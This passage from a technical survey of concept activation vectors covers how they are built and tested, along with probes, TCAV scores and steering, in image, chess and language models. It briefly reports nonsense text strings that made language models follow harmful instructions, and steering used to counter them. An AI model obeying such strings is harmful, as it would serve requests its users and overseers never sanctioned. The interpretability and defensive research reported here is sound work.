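### Regularisation and scaling

The tilt depends partly on λ. In the two-neuron example, ridge regression gives a CAV along (1 + λ, −0.8). The tilt is 39 degrees at λ = 0, 22 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 9. As λ grows, ridge regression approaches the mean difference, and so do logistic regression and SVMs if the two sets are the same size. Analysts usually pick λ by accuracy on held-out examples. With plenty of data, that would favour the largest tilt in this example, because the AUROC is highest at λ = 0.

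The scale of each neuron's values also affects the CAV. Suppose the concept raises two neurons by 1 each and their noise is independent, with a variance of 1. The mean difference and the linear discriminant's weights both point along (1, 1). If the first neuron's values are multiplied by 10, the mean difference becomes (10, 1), which is correct because the concept now raises that neuron by 10. The discriminant's weights become (0.1, 1), because a tenth of the original weight on the first neuron now produces the same scores. The two CAVs are now 79 degrees apart, although the layer contains the same information. Pahde and colleagues prove the same inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty, and note that people often neglect to rescale the neurons before training CAVs.

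Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation before training puts the neurons on the same scale, but the analyst then has to convert the trained vector back. To detect the concept in the original activations, the analyst divides each entry by that neuron's standard deviation, which gives (0.1, 1) again. To describe a movement in the original activation space, the analyst multiplies instead, which gives (10, 1). It is easy to use the detection vector for a movement by mistake. Rescaling doesn't remove the 39-degree tilt, because both neurons in that example already have the same variance.

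### Tests on edited images

The true direction of a real concept is rarely known, so Pahde and colleagues made images in which they controlled the concept. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin images, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a collection used to estimate children's bone age. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a particular shape, with every other part chosen at random.

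For each test image, they recorded the activation with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction for that image. They then measured each CAV's average cosine with these differences, which they call its alignment. The mean-difference CAV was better aligned than the SVM's in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets, although the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the neurons improved the alignment of the classifier CAVs, but it remained lower than that of the mean-difference CAV.

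This comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, which makes its better result less surprising. Averaging the true directions over many images gives the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, which is itself a mean difference, calculated on matched pairs. This is still the right standard for measuring what adding a timestamp does to the activations.

Other results don't depend on that choice. The neurons with the largest entries in the mean-difference CAV responded to timestamps, while many of the top neurons in the SVM's CAV responded to unrelated things. When Pahde and colleagues wrongly labelled a growing share of clean images as having a timestamp, the classifier CAVs deteriorated quickly, but the mean-difference CAV deteriorated little. Random labelling errors are a mild test, though, and someone who deliberately tampers with the examples can distort a CAV.

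The birds can be used to check TCAV. A network can recognise each class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the score was from 0.5, a distance of at most 0.5. The mean difference reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifier CAVs did not, although most of them were more than 90% accurate on new images. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum. The sensitivity there was positive across the whole image rather than concentrated on the relevant part, so noise elsewhere affected the score less. The measure also gives the maximum to a TCAV score of 0, even though that score would mean that the defining part always counts against its class.

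The choice of method doesn't always change the conclusion. When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated some of the original TCAV experiments on GoogleNet, they found with both the SVM and FastCAV that polka dots and stripes mattered more than zigzags for recognising ladybirds.

### Removing a shortcut

If a network has learned to diagnose melanoma from timestamps, one way to remove this shortcut is to train the network further with an added penalty, the square of its sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. If the CAV points in the wrong direction, the penalty makes the network less sensitive to something other than the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues tried this with each kind of CAV, then measured accuracy on test images that all contained the timestamp or the extra brightness. The table shows the best of the four classifier methods in each case. This favors the classifier methods, because an analyst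 would not know in advance which one to use.

| Network | Shortcut | No correction | Best classifier CAV | Mean-difference CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
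| Vision transformer | Brightness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The large gain is for VGG16 with timestamps, and most of the others are small. The correction can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. When VGG16 was corrected for brightness, the SVM's CAV lowered accuracy on unaltered X-rays from 0.78 to 0.69, while the mean difference left it at 0.78.

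The mean difference did worse in some comparisons. After VGG16 was corrected for timestamps, its remaining sensitivity to them, measured as the TCAV score's distance from 0.5, was 0.10 with the mean difference and 0.07 with logistic regression. For real sticking plasters in the skin images, the vision transformer's distance was 0.11 after correction with the mean difference, worse than the 0.05 with no correction. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues also tried ResNet-18 on the brightened X-rays, where accuracy reached 0.74 with logistic regression but only 0.67 with the mean difference. They suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the brightness direction. The mean difference picks up such signals, just as the stripes CAV pointed partly towards grass.

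Pahde and colleagues advise choosing the method based on the task. Classifier weights suit detecting whether an input contains a concept. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a list of concepts and predicts from those scores. Mean differences suit tasks that need an accurate direction, such as measuring sensitivity or removing a shortcut. An analyst can easily calculate both, using the classifier to check whether the layer contains the concept and the mean difference to test how the model uses it. If the two methods give opposite signs for an effect, the conclusion isn't ready to report.

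### Concepts that no single direction captures

All of these methods return a single direction, even when one is not enough to represent the concept. For example, suppose the concept is "extreme temperature" and a neuron's value is −2 for freezing, 0 for mild and 2 for boiling. With equal numbers of freezing and boiling examples, the positive average is 0, the same as the negative average, so the mean difference is zero. A linear classifier does little better, because no single cut-off separates both extremes from mild.

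Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022 for such cases. A region can have a curved boundary or several separate parts, so it could include both ends of the temperature scale, but it doesn't provide a single vector to project onto. Concept gradients recover a direction at each point by training a curved scoring function for the concept and taking its gradient there. If the score for extreme temperature is the square of the neuron's value, the gradient is 4 at boiling and −4 at freezing. The direction of "more extreme" therefore reverses between the two ends, which a fixed CAV can't reproduce.

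Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, keeps a single vector but builds it from the examples nearest the border between two concepts. The method finds pairs of close neighbours on opposite sides, takes the difference within each pair, scales each difference to length one, and searches for the vector most similar to all of them. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, stepping along the boundary vector from one digit to another almost always raised the output for the target digit more than stepping along the classifier-weight CAV. Boundary vectors also added up correctly more often. For example, the vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 should resemble the vector from 1 to 3.

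Walker did not compare the pair-based directions with mean differences, which would have been a more interesting comparison. The search for pairs also becomes slow with large probe sets, since its running time grows with the square of the number of examples, and in a vision transformer it found fewer and fewer pairs in later layers. A stronger effect on the output does not prove that a direction represents the concept better, because the direction that raises an output fastest is always its gradient, which need not correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

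## Which concepts have been recovered, and how to check a direction

A CAV is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether it captures a concept such as stripes or only the difference between two random sets of images. The analyst has to test it on inputs that weren't used to build it. The usual tests check different properties, so a CAV can pass several of them and still represent something other than the concept it is named after.

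### Held-out examples

The simplest test is to hold out some labelled examples and measure how well the CAV separates them. A high score doesn't rule out that the CAV is detecting fields instead of horses, because the held-out horses probably stand in fields too.

A high score also doesn't mean that the direction is accurate. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built mean-difference CAVs for 1,036 concepts in language models, using short stories that show either the concept or its opposite. With only 8 stories on each side, the CAVs already separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two CAVs for the same concept, built from different sets of 8 stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, which puts them more than 60 degrees apart. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about 0.65 with the direction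 that unlimited stories would give. The rest of each vector is noise, which spreads out the scores of the concept stories and the opposite stories but doesn't bring their averages together. So 8 stories on each side may be enough to detect a concept, but they are far too few to measure angles between directions. With 128 stories on each side, the AUROC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine to at least 0.91.

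### Random and shuffled labels

A flexible enough classifier can learn a task itself, so its accuracy may not show what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained classifiers, called probes, to predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict those. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

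| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise almost any labels. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4).

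The comparison between layers is less reliable than the one between probes, because control accuracy also depends on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. It should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe's capacity to memorise.

This kind of control works because the same words recur in the training and test sentences. The photographs in a probe set usually don't recur, so no classifier can predict random labels for new photographs. Shuffled labels should therefore give an AUROC near 0.5 even if the real CAV has picked up the background instead of the concept.

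Shuffling the labels is still useful for showing how high a score can go by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for probes that judge whether answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer in one model reached 0.622. Anyone who reports the best of many layers should therefore compare it with the best shuffled layer, not with 0.5. The paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness and not some spurious property is too strong, because shuffling breaks the link between the activations and the labels whether that link comes from correctness or from something that accompanies it, such as the length of the answer.

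A better control shuffles the labels but preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels only among activations at the same position keeps the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone can't explain their performance.

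*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends an equivalent check for a probe set, which is to train the strongest possible classifier on the surface differences between the two sets. For text, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a classifier whose only input is how often each word occurs. If this classifier separates warm sentences from cold ones as well as the CAV does, the analyst has no evidence that the direction represents more than vocabulary.

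### Ranking and generating inputs

Sorting new inputs by their projection or cosine shows more directly what a CAV responds to. Kim and colleagues built a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women. They suggest sorting as a way to find biases in the examples, since an accuracy score would not have revealed these associations.

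However, people easily find a theme in any three pictures once they know what to look for. It is safer to also look at the middle and bottom of the ranking, and to ask someone who doesn't know the concept's name what the top pictures have in common.

For images, the analyst can also generate an input that maximises the projection onto the CAV. The method, a version of Deep Dream, starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to move the activation further along the CAV. Kim and colleagues did this for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies, and the resulting patterns resembled the intended concepts. Such images can also reveal unwanted features. For example, when earlier researchers generated an image for a neuron that responded to dumbbells, it included an arm holding the dumbbell. But the method also produces a pattern for a random direction, and the patterns don't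 look like ordinary photographs. They show what produces an extreme projection, which may differ from what separates typical pictures with the concept from those without it.

### Transfer to new data

A CAV that relies on a quirk of its probe set should fail on examples from elsewhere. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three ways to test this with text, using moral judgements as an example. The analyst can leave all sentences containing a particular word out of training and test on those, paraphrase the test sentences, or write sentences in which a suspicious word no longer goes with its usual label. The study itself uses pairs of sentences that share a morally loaded verb, so that only the context differs. Its probe still scored 0.85 on kinds of sentence it wasn't trained on.

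Scherbakov and colleagues tested transfer by holding out all the stories in one language, in one genre, or from one of the two language models that generated them. The median AUROC on the held-out stories was at least 0.993 in every case. But CAVs built separately from each model's stories had a median cosine of about 0.87, compared with more than 0.99 for CAVs built from random halves of the combined collection, which were the same size as each model's set. The model that generated the stories therefore affects the direction, although it hardly affects classification.

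Testing whether a CAV transfers to a second dataset can't reveal a concept that accompanies the target in both datasets. If the horses in both stand in fields, a CAV meant to represent "horse" could instead represent "horse in a field" and still transfer.

### Images and brain recordings

In the first CAV experiments, published in final form in 2018, Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy at each layer. CAVs for colours were accurate throughout an image classifier, while those for people and objects became more accurate in later layers. This fits the older finding that early layers detect simple features such as edges and later layers combine them. Kim and colleagues treated the accuracies as a lower bound on what each layer has learned, since a better concept classifier might find a concept in an earlier layer.

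Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied CAVs to electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Few people can see whether such a recording shows a concept, so the researchers began with cases where they knew the answer. Their network classified recordings by whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left or right fist. When they used left-fist recordings as the concept, the TCAV score for "left fist" was significantly above 0.5, and with right-fist recordings it was significantly below. A CAV for activity in the movement and touch areas on the right side of the brain, which serve the left hand, had a positive effect at all five layers they tested. CAVs for the primary visual cortex, which should be irrelevant, had no significant effect on either side. Checks like these can catch mistakes in the code or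 the choice of data, but passing them doesn't show that CAVs for subtler concepts, such as particular patterns of epilepsy, are valid.

### Chess

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, so it had no human games to learn human concepts from. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network. They took some from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, another chess program, and wrote 116 more themselves. They trained linear probes, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, at each of 20 layers and at many points in AlphaZero's training. For graded concepts, each probe used 100,000 positions from human games, with another 30,000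 for the final test.

They also trained probes on random targets and on the raw description of the board. The second comparison matters because some concepts can be read directly from the input. For example, a probe can recover the number of pieces from the raw board, so finding that number in a later layer doesn't show what the network has computed.

Stockfish's overall score does need computation, and the network learned to represent it well. After 64,000 training steps, a probe could predict the score from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75, up from a very low value early in training. An r² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Threats of checkmate by the opponent became easier to read with each layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other concepts, including threats in general and the difference in pieces, were most readable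 in an early layer and became harder to read after that. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors were very largest, it predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such a capture, because its search plays the exchange out. The direction therefore represents something close to Stockfish's score, but differs from it systematically in a way that the r² doesn't reveal.

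Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. Their method finds the vector with the smallest total weight for which every positive example has at least as high a projection as every negative one. They first tested it on labelled concepts. On new positions, this ordering held 95–99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 90–92% for strategic themes and only 73–77% for Stockfish's concepts. Moving the activations along the vector for a strategic theme made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, and vectors with higher held-out accuracy helped more.

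New concepts have no labels, so Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with continuations it had rated worse. They looked for a vector whose projection was higher at every step of the preferred one. Many such vectors would apply to just one position, so they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on other positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for those vectors about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

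Finally, four grandmasters were tested on the surviving concepts. Each player solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group studied analysis of unrelated positions, so the players may have learned the concepts or may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The earlier network's improvement is better evidence, because Schut and colleagues found that training it on the concept positions helped significantly more than training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

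### A thousand concepts in language models

Collecting good examples by hand limits most studies to a few concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues avoided this by having two language models write the examples. For each concept, they supplied an opposite and a short description of the contrast, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward system for credit. The writing model generated a situation and wrote two versions of it, one for each side, with the same characters and setting. The set covers five languages and ten genres, with 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. Generating all 2,072,000 stories cost about $500.

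This gives a relative CAV for every pair. Scherbakov and colleagues chose named opposites because a CAV for "calm" built against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, would largely measure how pleasant an emotion is. They calculated the CAVs in three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b), each before and after it was trained to follow instructions. They averaged the activations over each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50.

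To test the CAVs on text not written for the test, they searched 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 top-ranked texts and marked the words with the strongest scores. Another language model judged whether the marked words expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in every model, and 920 to 953 pairs had at least 64 confirmed examples in a single collection.

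A test that requires only one success among so many texts is easy to pass. The judge confirmed only 49–54% of the top-ranked texts, which is more informative but hard to interpret without the rate for randomly chosen texts. That rate would probably be high for a broad concept such as formality and close to zero for a rare one. The judge was also told which concept to look for.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tried steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. They gave each model neutral prompts on the theme of each pair and pushed its activations towards one side or the other. The judge rated each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance and for fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. The best settings averaged 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for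 gemma. For comparison, a response rated 2 on one measure and 1 on the other two would score 1.2.

Strong steering damaged the writing. Steering towards the opposite of the concept with a vector half as long as a typical activation made 47% of Qwen's responses highly repetitive, compared with 19% of Llama's and 2% of gemma's. Some successes are ambiguous. When Llama was steered towards terseness and asked for help with an office policy, it answered only "I can't help with that," which is terse but also a refusal.

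A control with random vectors shows how much of an effect is specific to the chosen direction. Scherbakov and colleagues studied strings of nonsense text that made models follow harmful instructions, and steered against the concepts these strings had activated. This lowered Qwen's average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same strength lowered it to 0.377, a drop about a third as large. In Llama, the chosen directions lowered the average from 0.340 to 0.201, and random ones had almost no effect.

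### Strong signals in a few tokens

When searching real text, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked each passage by its most extreme tokens instead of its average. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain why this works better in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They used texts and images in which people had marked where each concept appears. The networks they studied were transformers, which split images into patches and treat these as tokens. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the marked areas had higher projections than 98% of the tokens from inputs without the concept. But most images that contained a concept had at least one token that stood out clearly, which Goldberg and colleagues call a SuperActivator.

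They then compared ways to decide whether an input contains a concept. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Strongest token | Average of tokens | Last token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
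| Pascal (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces (surfaces) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The last token did about as well as a randomly chosen one, though it may still be the right choice for a concept that belongs to the whole input, such as logical validity. Detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of tokens inside the marked areas passed. A lower threshold caught more of the concept but also too many tokens from elsewhere. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention, the step that passes information between tokens. They prove that, under simplified conditions, attention at first widens the gaps between tokens that already have high scores faster than it widens the gaps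 between the rest.

A calculation shows what averaging does to such a signal. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and projections of unrelated tokens vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Five tokens express anger and have a projection of 4. They raise the text's average by 5 × 4 / 200 = 0.1. Averages of 200 unrelated tokens have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the angry text is only 1.4 standard deviations above normal. In a text of 800 tokens with the same five angry ones, the difference shrinks to 0.7. The strongest token still has a projection of 4, compared with a typical maximum of about 2.7 among 200 unrelated tokens and 3.2 among 800. (Real tokens aren't independent, so the exact numbers would differ.)

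A low average projection is therefore poor evidence that a long text lacks a concept. The maximum projection is more likely to be high by chance in longer texts, so its threshold should be set using texts of similar length. Averaging is still reasonable for building a CAV from stories written to show the concept throughout, and for measuring concepts such as formality that affect almost every sentence.

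### Where recovery is weak

Emotions in short texts are among the hardest cases. The F1 score of 0.45 on GoEmotions is well above the alternatives but too low for most practical uses. Specialised technical concepts are also hard to confirm. Scherbakov and colleagues found the fewest real examples for concepts about computer code and attacks on AI systems, such as safe memory access versus memory errors. These examples may be rare in chats and web pages, so the shortage is not clear evidence against the CAVs.

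Some moral contrasts need many more examples than others before their CAVs converge. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were all among the slowest 5% of pairs in every model, while contrasts between uniformity and diversity converged quickly. Vocabulary explains much of the difference. CAVs converged more slowly when the two sets of stories used more similar words, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. Stories about a liar and an honest person, for example, can use nearly the same words. The CAVs that converged quickly may therefore partly represent the words that distinguish the two sets rather than the moral contrast.

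In chess, the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could barely recover mostly involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be a limitation of the probe, because its penalty restricts it to a few of a layer's 16,384 numbers and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece. They give a similar example in which a network marks a threatened queen on whichever square it stands. A probe limited to a few weights will cover the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest, even though the network represents the threat perfectly.

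## Testing whether the model's output depends on the concept

The probing experiments showed that a concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the output. To test whether it affects the output, the analyst has to change something and measure what happens. The easiest change is a tiny step of the activation along the CAV, which takes only a calculation. A larger step requires running the rest of the network again, and changing the concept in the input requires finding or making new pictures or texts. The tests that take more work come closer to showing what the model's output would have been if the concept had been different, which is usually what people want to know.

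### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Take one input with activation a at the chosen layer, and let h(a) be the network's output for one class, calculated from that activation. The output is usually the logit, which is the class's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. A step of size ε along a CAV v of length one changes the output from h(a) to h(a + εv). The sensitivity is the change per unit of step as the step shrinks towards zero:

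S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε.

This has a simple formula. The step changes neuron i by εvᵢ. If the output changes at a rate gᵢ with that neuron, the neuron contributes about εvᵢgᵢ to the change in the output. Adding up the contributions and dividing by ε gives

S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … = ∇h(a) · v,

where the gradient ∇h(a) is the list of all the rates. For example, suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1, 0.2) and the CAV is (2, 0, 1), which is (0.89, 0, 0.45) at length one. The sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.45, or about 0.54. The second neuron has the strongest effect on the output but contributes nothing, because the CAV doesn't involve it.

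Sensitivity is easy to confuse with projection. The projection estimates how much of the concept an input already shows, while the sensitivity estimates how the output would change with slightly more of it. For example, a picture full of stripes can have a high projection for the concept "striped" but zero sensitivity to it.

The gradient usually differs from one input to the next, so Kim and colleagues summarize a whole class with the TCAV score:

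TCAV score = (inputs of the class with S > 0) / (all inputs of the class).

Suppose five pictures of zebras have sensitivities to stripes of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.02 and −0.3. Three of the five are positive, so the score is 0.6. The mean sensitivity is 1.08 / 5 = 0.216. The table shows how the score and the mean change when the sensitivities change.

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
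| 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.02, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, **0.02**, −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.224 |
| **0.09**, 0.4, 0.1, −0.02, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.054 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Changing one picture's sensitivity from −0.02 to 0.02 would hardly affect any prediction, but it raises the score by 0.2. Cutting the largest sensitivity to a tenth of its value lowers the mean by three-quarters and leaves the score unchanged. Five negligible effects can therefore produce a perfect score. The mean can mislead too, because large effects in opposite directions cancel, as in the last row. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account. A plot of all the sensitivities would show whether the effects are negligible and whether large ones cancel.

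Rahman and colleagues found a high TCAV score where the effects were negligible. They trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it could learn nothing about melanoma, and its logits barely varied between real images (a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for proper classifiers). Yet its strongest TCAV result was 83% as large as the typical strongest result for the proper classifiers. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the output, so a model that barely responds can score nearly as high as one that responds strongly.

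*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* explains that people usually read a score near 1 as a push towards the class, a low score as a push away from it, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. They also run a significance test over repeated runs to check that the score differs from 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues replace the abrupt cut-off at zero with a smooth function. Both methods address variation between runs, but they don't show whether an effect is large enough to matter.

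### What the original experiments established

Kim and colleagues tested the score in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They added captions to the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, so that a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network did not need the captions.

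They then built one CAV for the picture of each class and another for its caption, using captioned images with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however reliable the captions were, and the picture's TCAV score was high in every network. For cucumbers, the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on images without captions. This is good evidence that TCAV can tell two very different concepts apart when one of them matters more. It is weaker evidence about concepts that usually appear together, such as stripes and grass. The known answer is also only approximate, because a network that classifies images accurately without captions may still use captions when they are present.

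The same networks were used to compare TCAV with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Fifty people recruited online looked at pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They rated the more important one higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Two types of map were tested, and when one gave people the right impression, the other did not. So people learned very little from these maps about which concept mattered. The experiment doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores any better, because none of the participants saw any.

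In two widely used image classifiers, many scores matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. Other scores suggested social bias. The concept "female" had a high score for the class "apron", and one racial group had a high score for "ping-pong ball". The networks had no labels for gender or race, so they must have learned these associations from the training photographs. But nobody knew in advance which concepts the networks relied on. The "female" CAV may partly represent long hair or kitchens, and the score would also be high if the network relied on those instead. A stronger test would change only the person in the photograph and keep the apron and the room the same.

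In the medical example, Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for a sign irrelevant to the diagnosis. For level 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. This seemed consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

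The explanation is incomplete because a high score for level 1 means that a step towards aneurysms usually raises the level 1 output, which by itself favours the correct grade. To cause the mistake, the step would have to raise the level 2 output by more. For example, if an image's sensitivities were 0.3 for level 1 and 0.8 for level 2, the level 2 output would rise faster by 0.5 per unit step, even though the image counts as positive in the level 1 score. An analyst who wants to explain a confusion between two classes should therefore calculate the sensitivity of the difference between their outputs. The retinopathy result is a useful lead for a doctor, and testing it would mean reducing the network's response to aneurysms and counting the mistakes again.

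### From small steps to large ones

A derivative gives the slope of the output at one point, and the slope can change within a short distance. Suppose the output depends on the projection p as 2p − p², as it might if a class usually has some stripes but is not covered in them. At p = 0.5 the slope is 1, so a step of 2 would raise the output by 2 if the slope stayed constant, but the step lowers the output from 0.75 to −1.25. The slope can also be zero when a larger step would change the output. If the output is zero until p reaches 2 and equals p − 2 after that, an input at p = 1 has a sensitivity of zero, but a step of 3 raises its output by 2. ReLU networks contain many such thresholds, and the slope gives the exact change in output only until a step switches a neuron on or off.

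Steering tests larger steps by replacing the activation a with a + λv, running the rest of the network, and recording how the output changes. A natural step size is the distance between the averages of the positive and negative sets, because adding the unscaled difference between them moves the average negative activation to the average positive one. Trying several values of λ shows whether the effect grows steadily or reverses. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any direction. In one of the tests by Scherbakov and colleagues, this was about a third of the effect. Because the input stays the same and the added vector is the only change, any difference in the output is an effect of that vector.

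The analyst can also remove the CAV's direction from an activation. If the CAV v is scaled to length one, subtracting (a · v)v from the activation a leaves a projection of zero. In the earlier example, with activation (3, 1, 2) and unscaled CAV (2, 0, 1), the result is (−0.2, 1, 0.4). But a layer that ends in ReLU never produces a negative number, so the later layers receive an activation unlike any from training. A projection of zero is also not typical of inputs without the concept, whose projections averaged 2.68. Lowering the projection only to that average gives (2.2, 1, 1.6), which looks much more like a real activation.

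Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons to distrust deletion tests in general. Setting a concept to a fixed value such as zero may remove it only partly, or remove other things with it, and a network can behave unpredictably on unrealistic activations. A large drop in accuracy may then come from these side effects rather than from the concept's importance. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that delete parts of the input, and notes that retraining the model on the altered inputs is one remedy.

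Kumar and Ahuja propose a test without deletion for concept directions that software finds automatically. If a list of concepts and their importances explains a model, then multiplying each concept's projection by its importance and adding the results should reproduce the model's outputs. For a ResNet-50 that recognised objects, the outputs reconstructed from one method's concepts had the same top class as the network's 99.7% of the time, but they put 38% of the probability on the wrong classes. Matching the top class is therefore weak evidence that the importances are right. The test works only at the last layer, where the network itself calculates its outputs by adding weighted projections.

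### Why steering often fails

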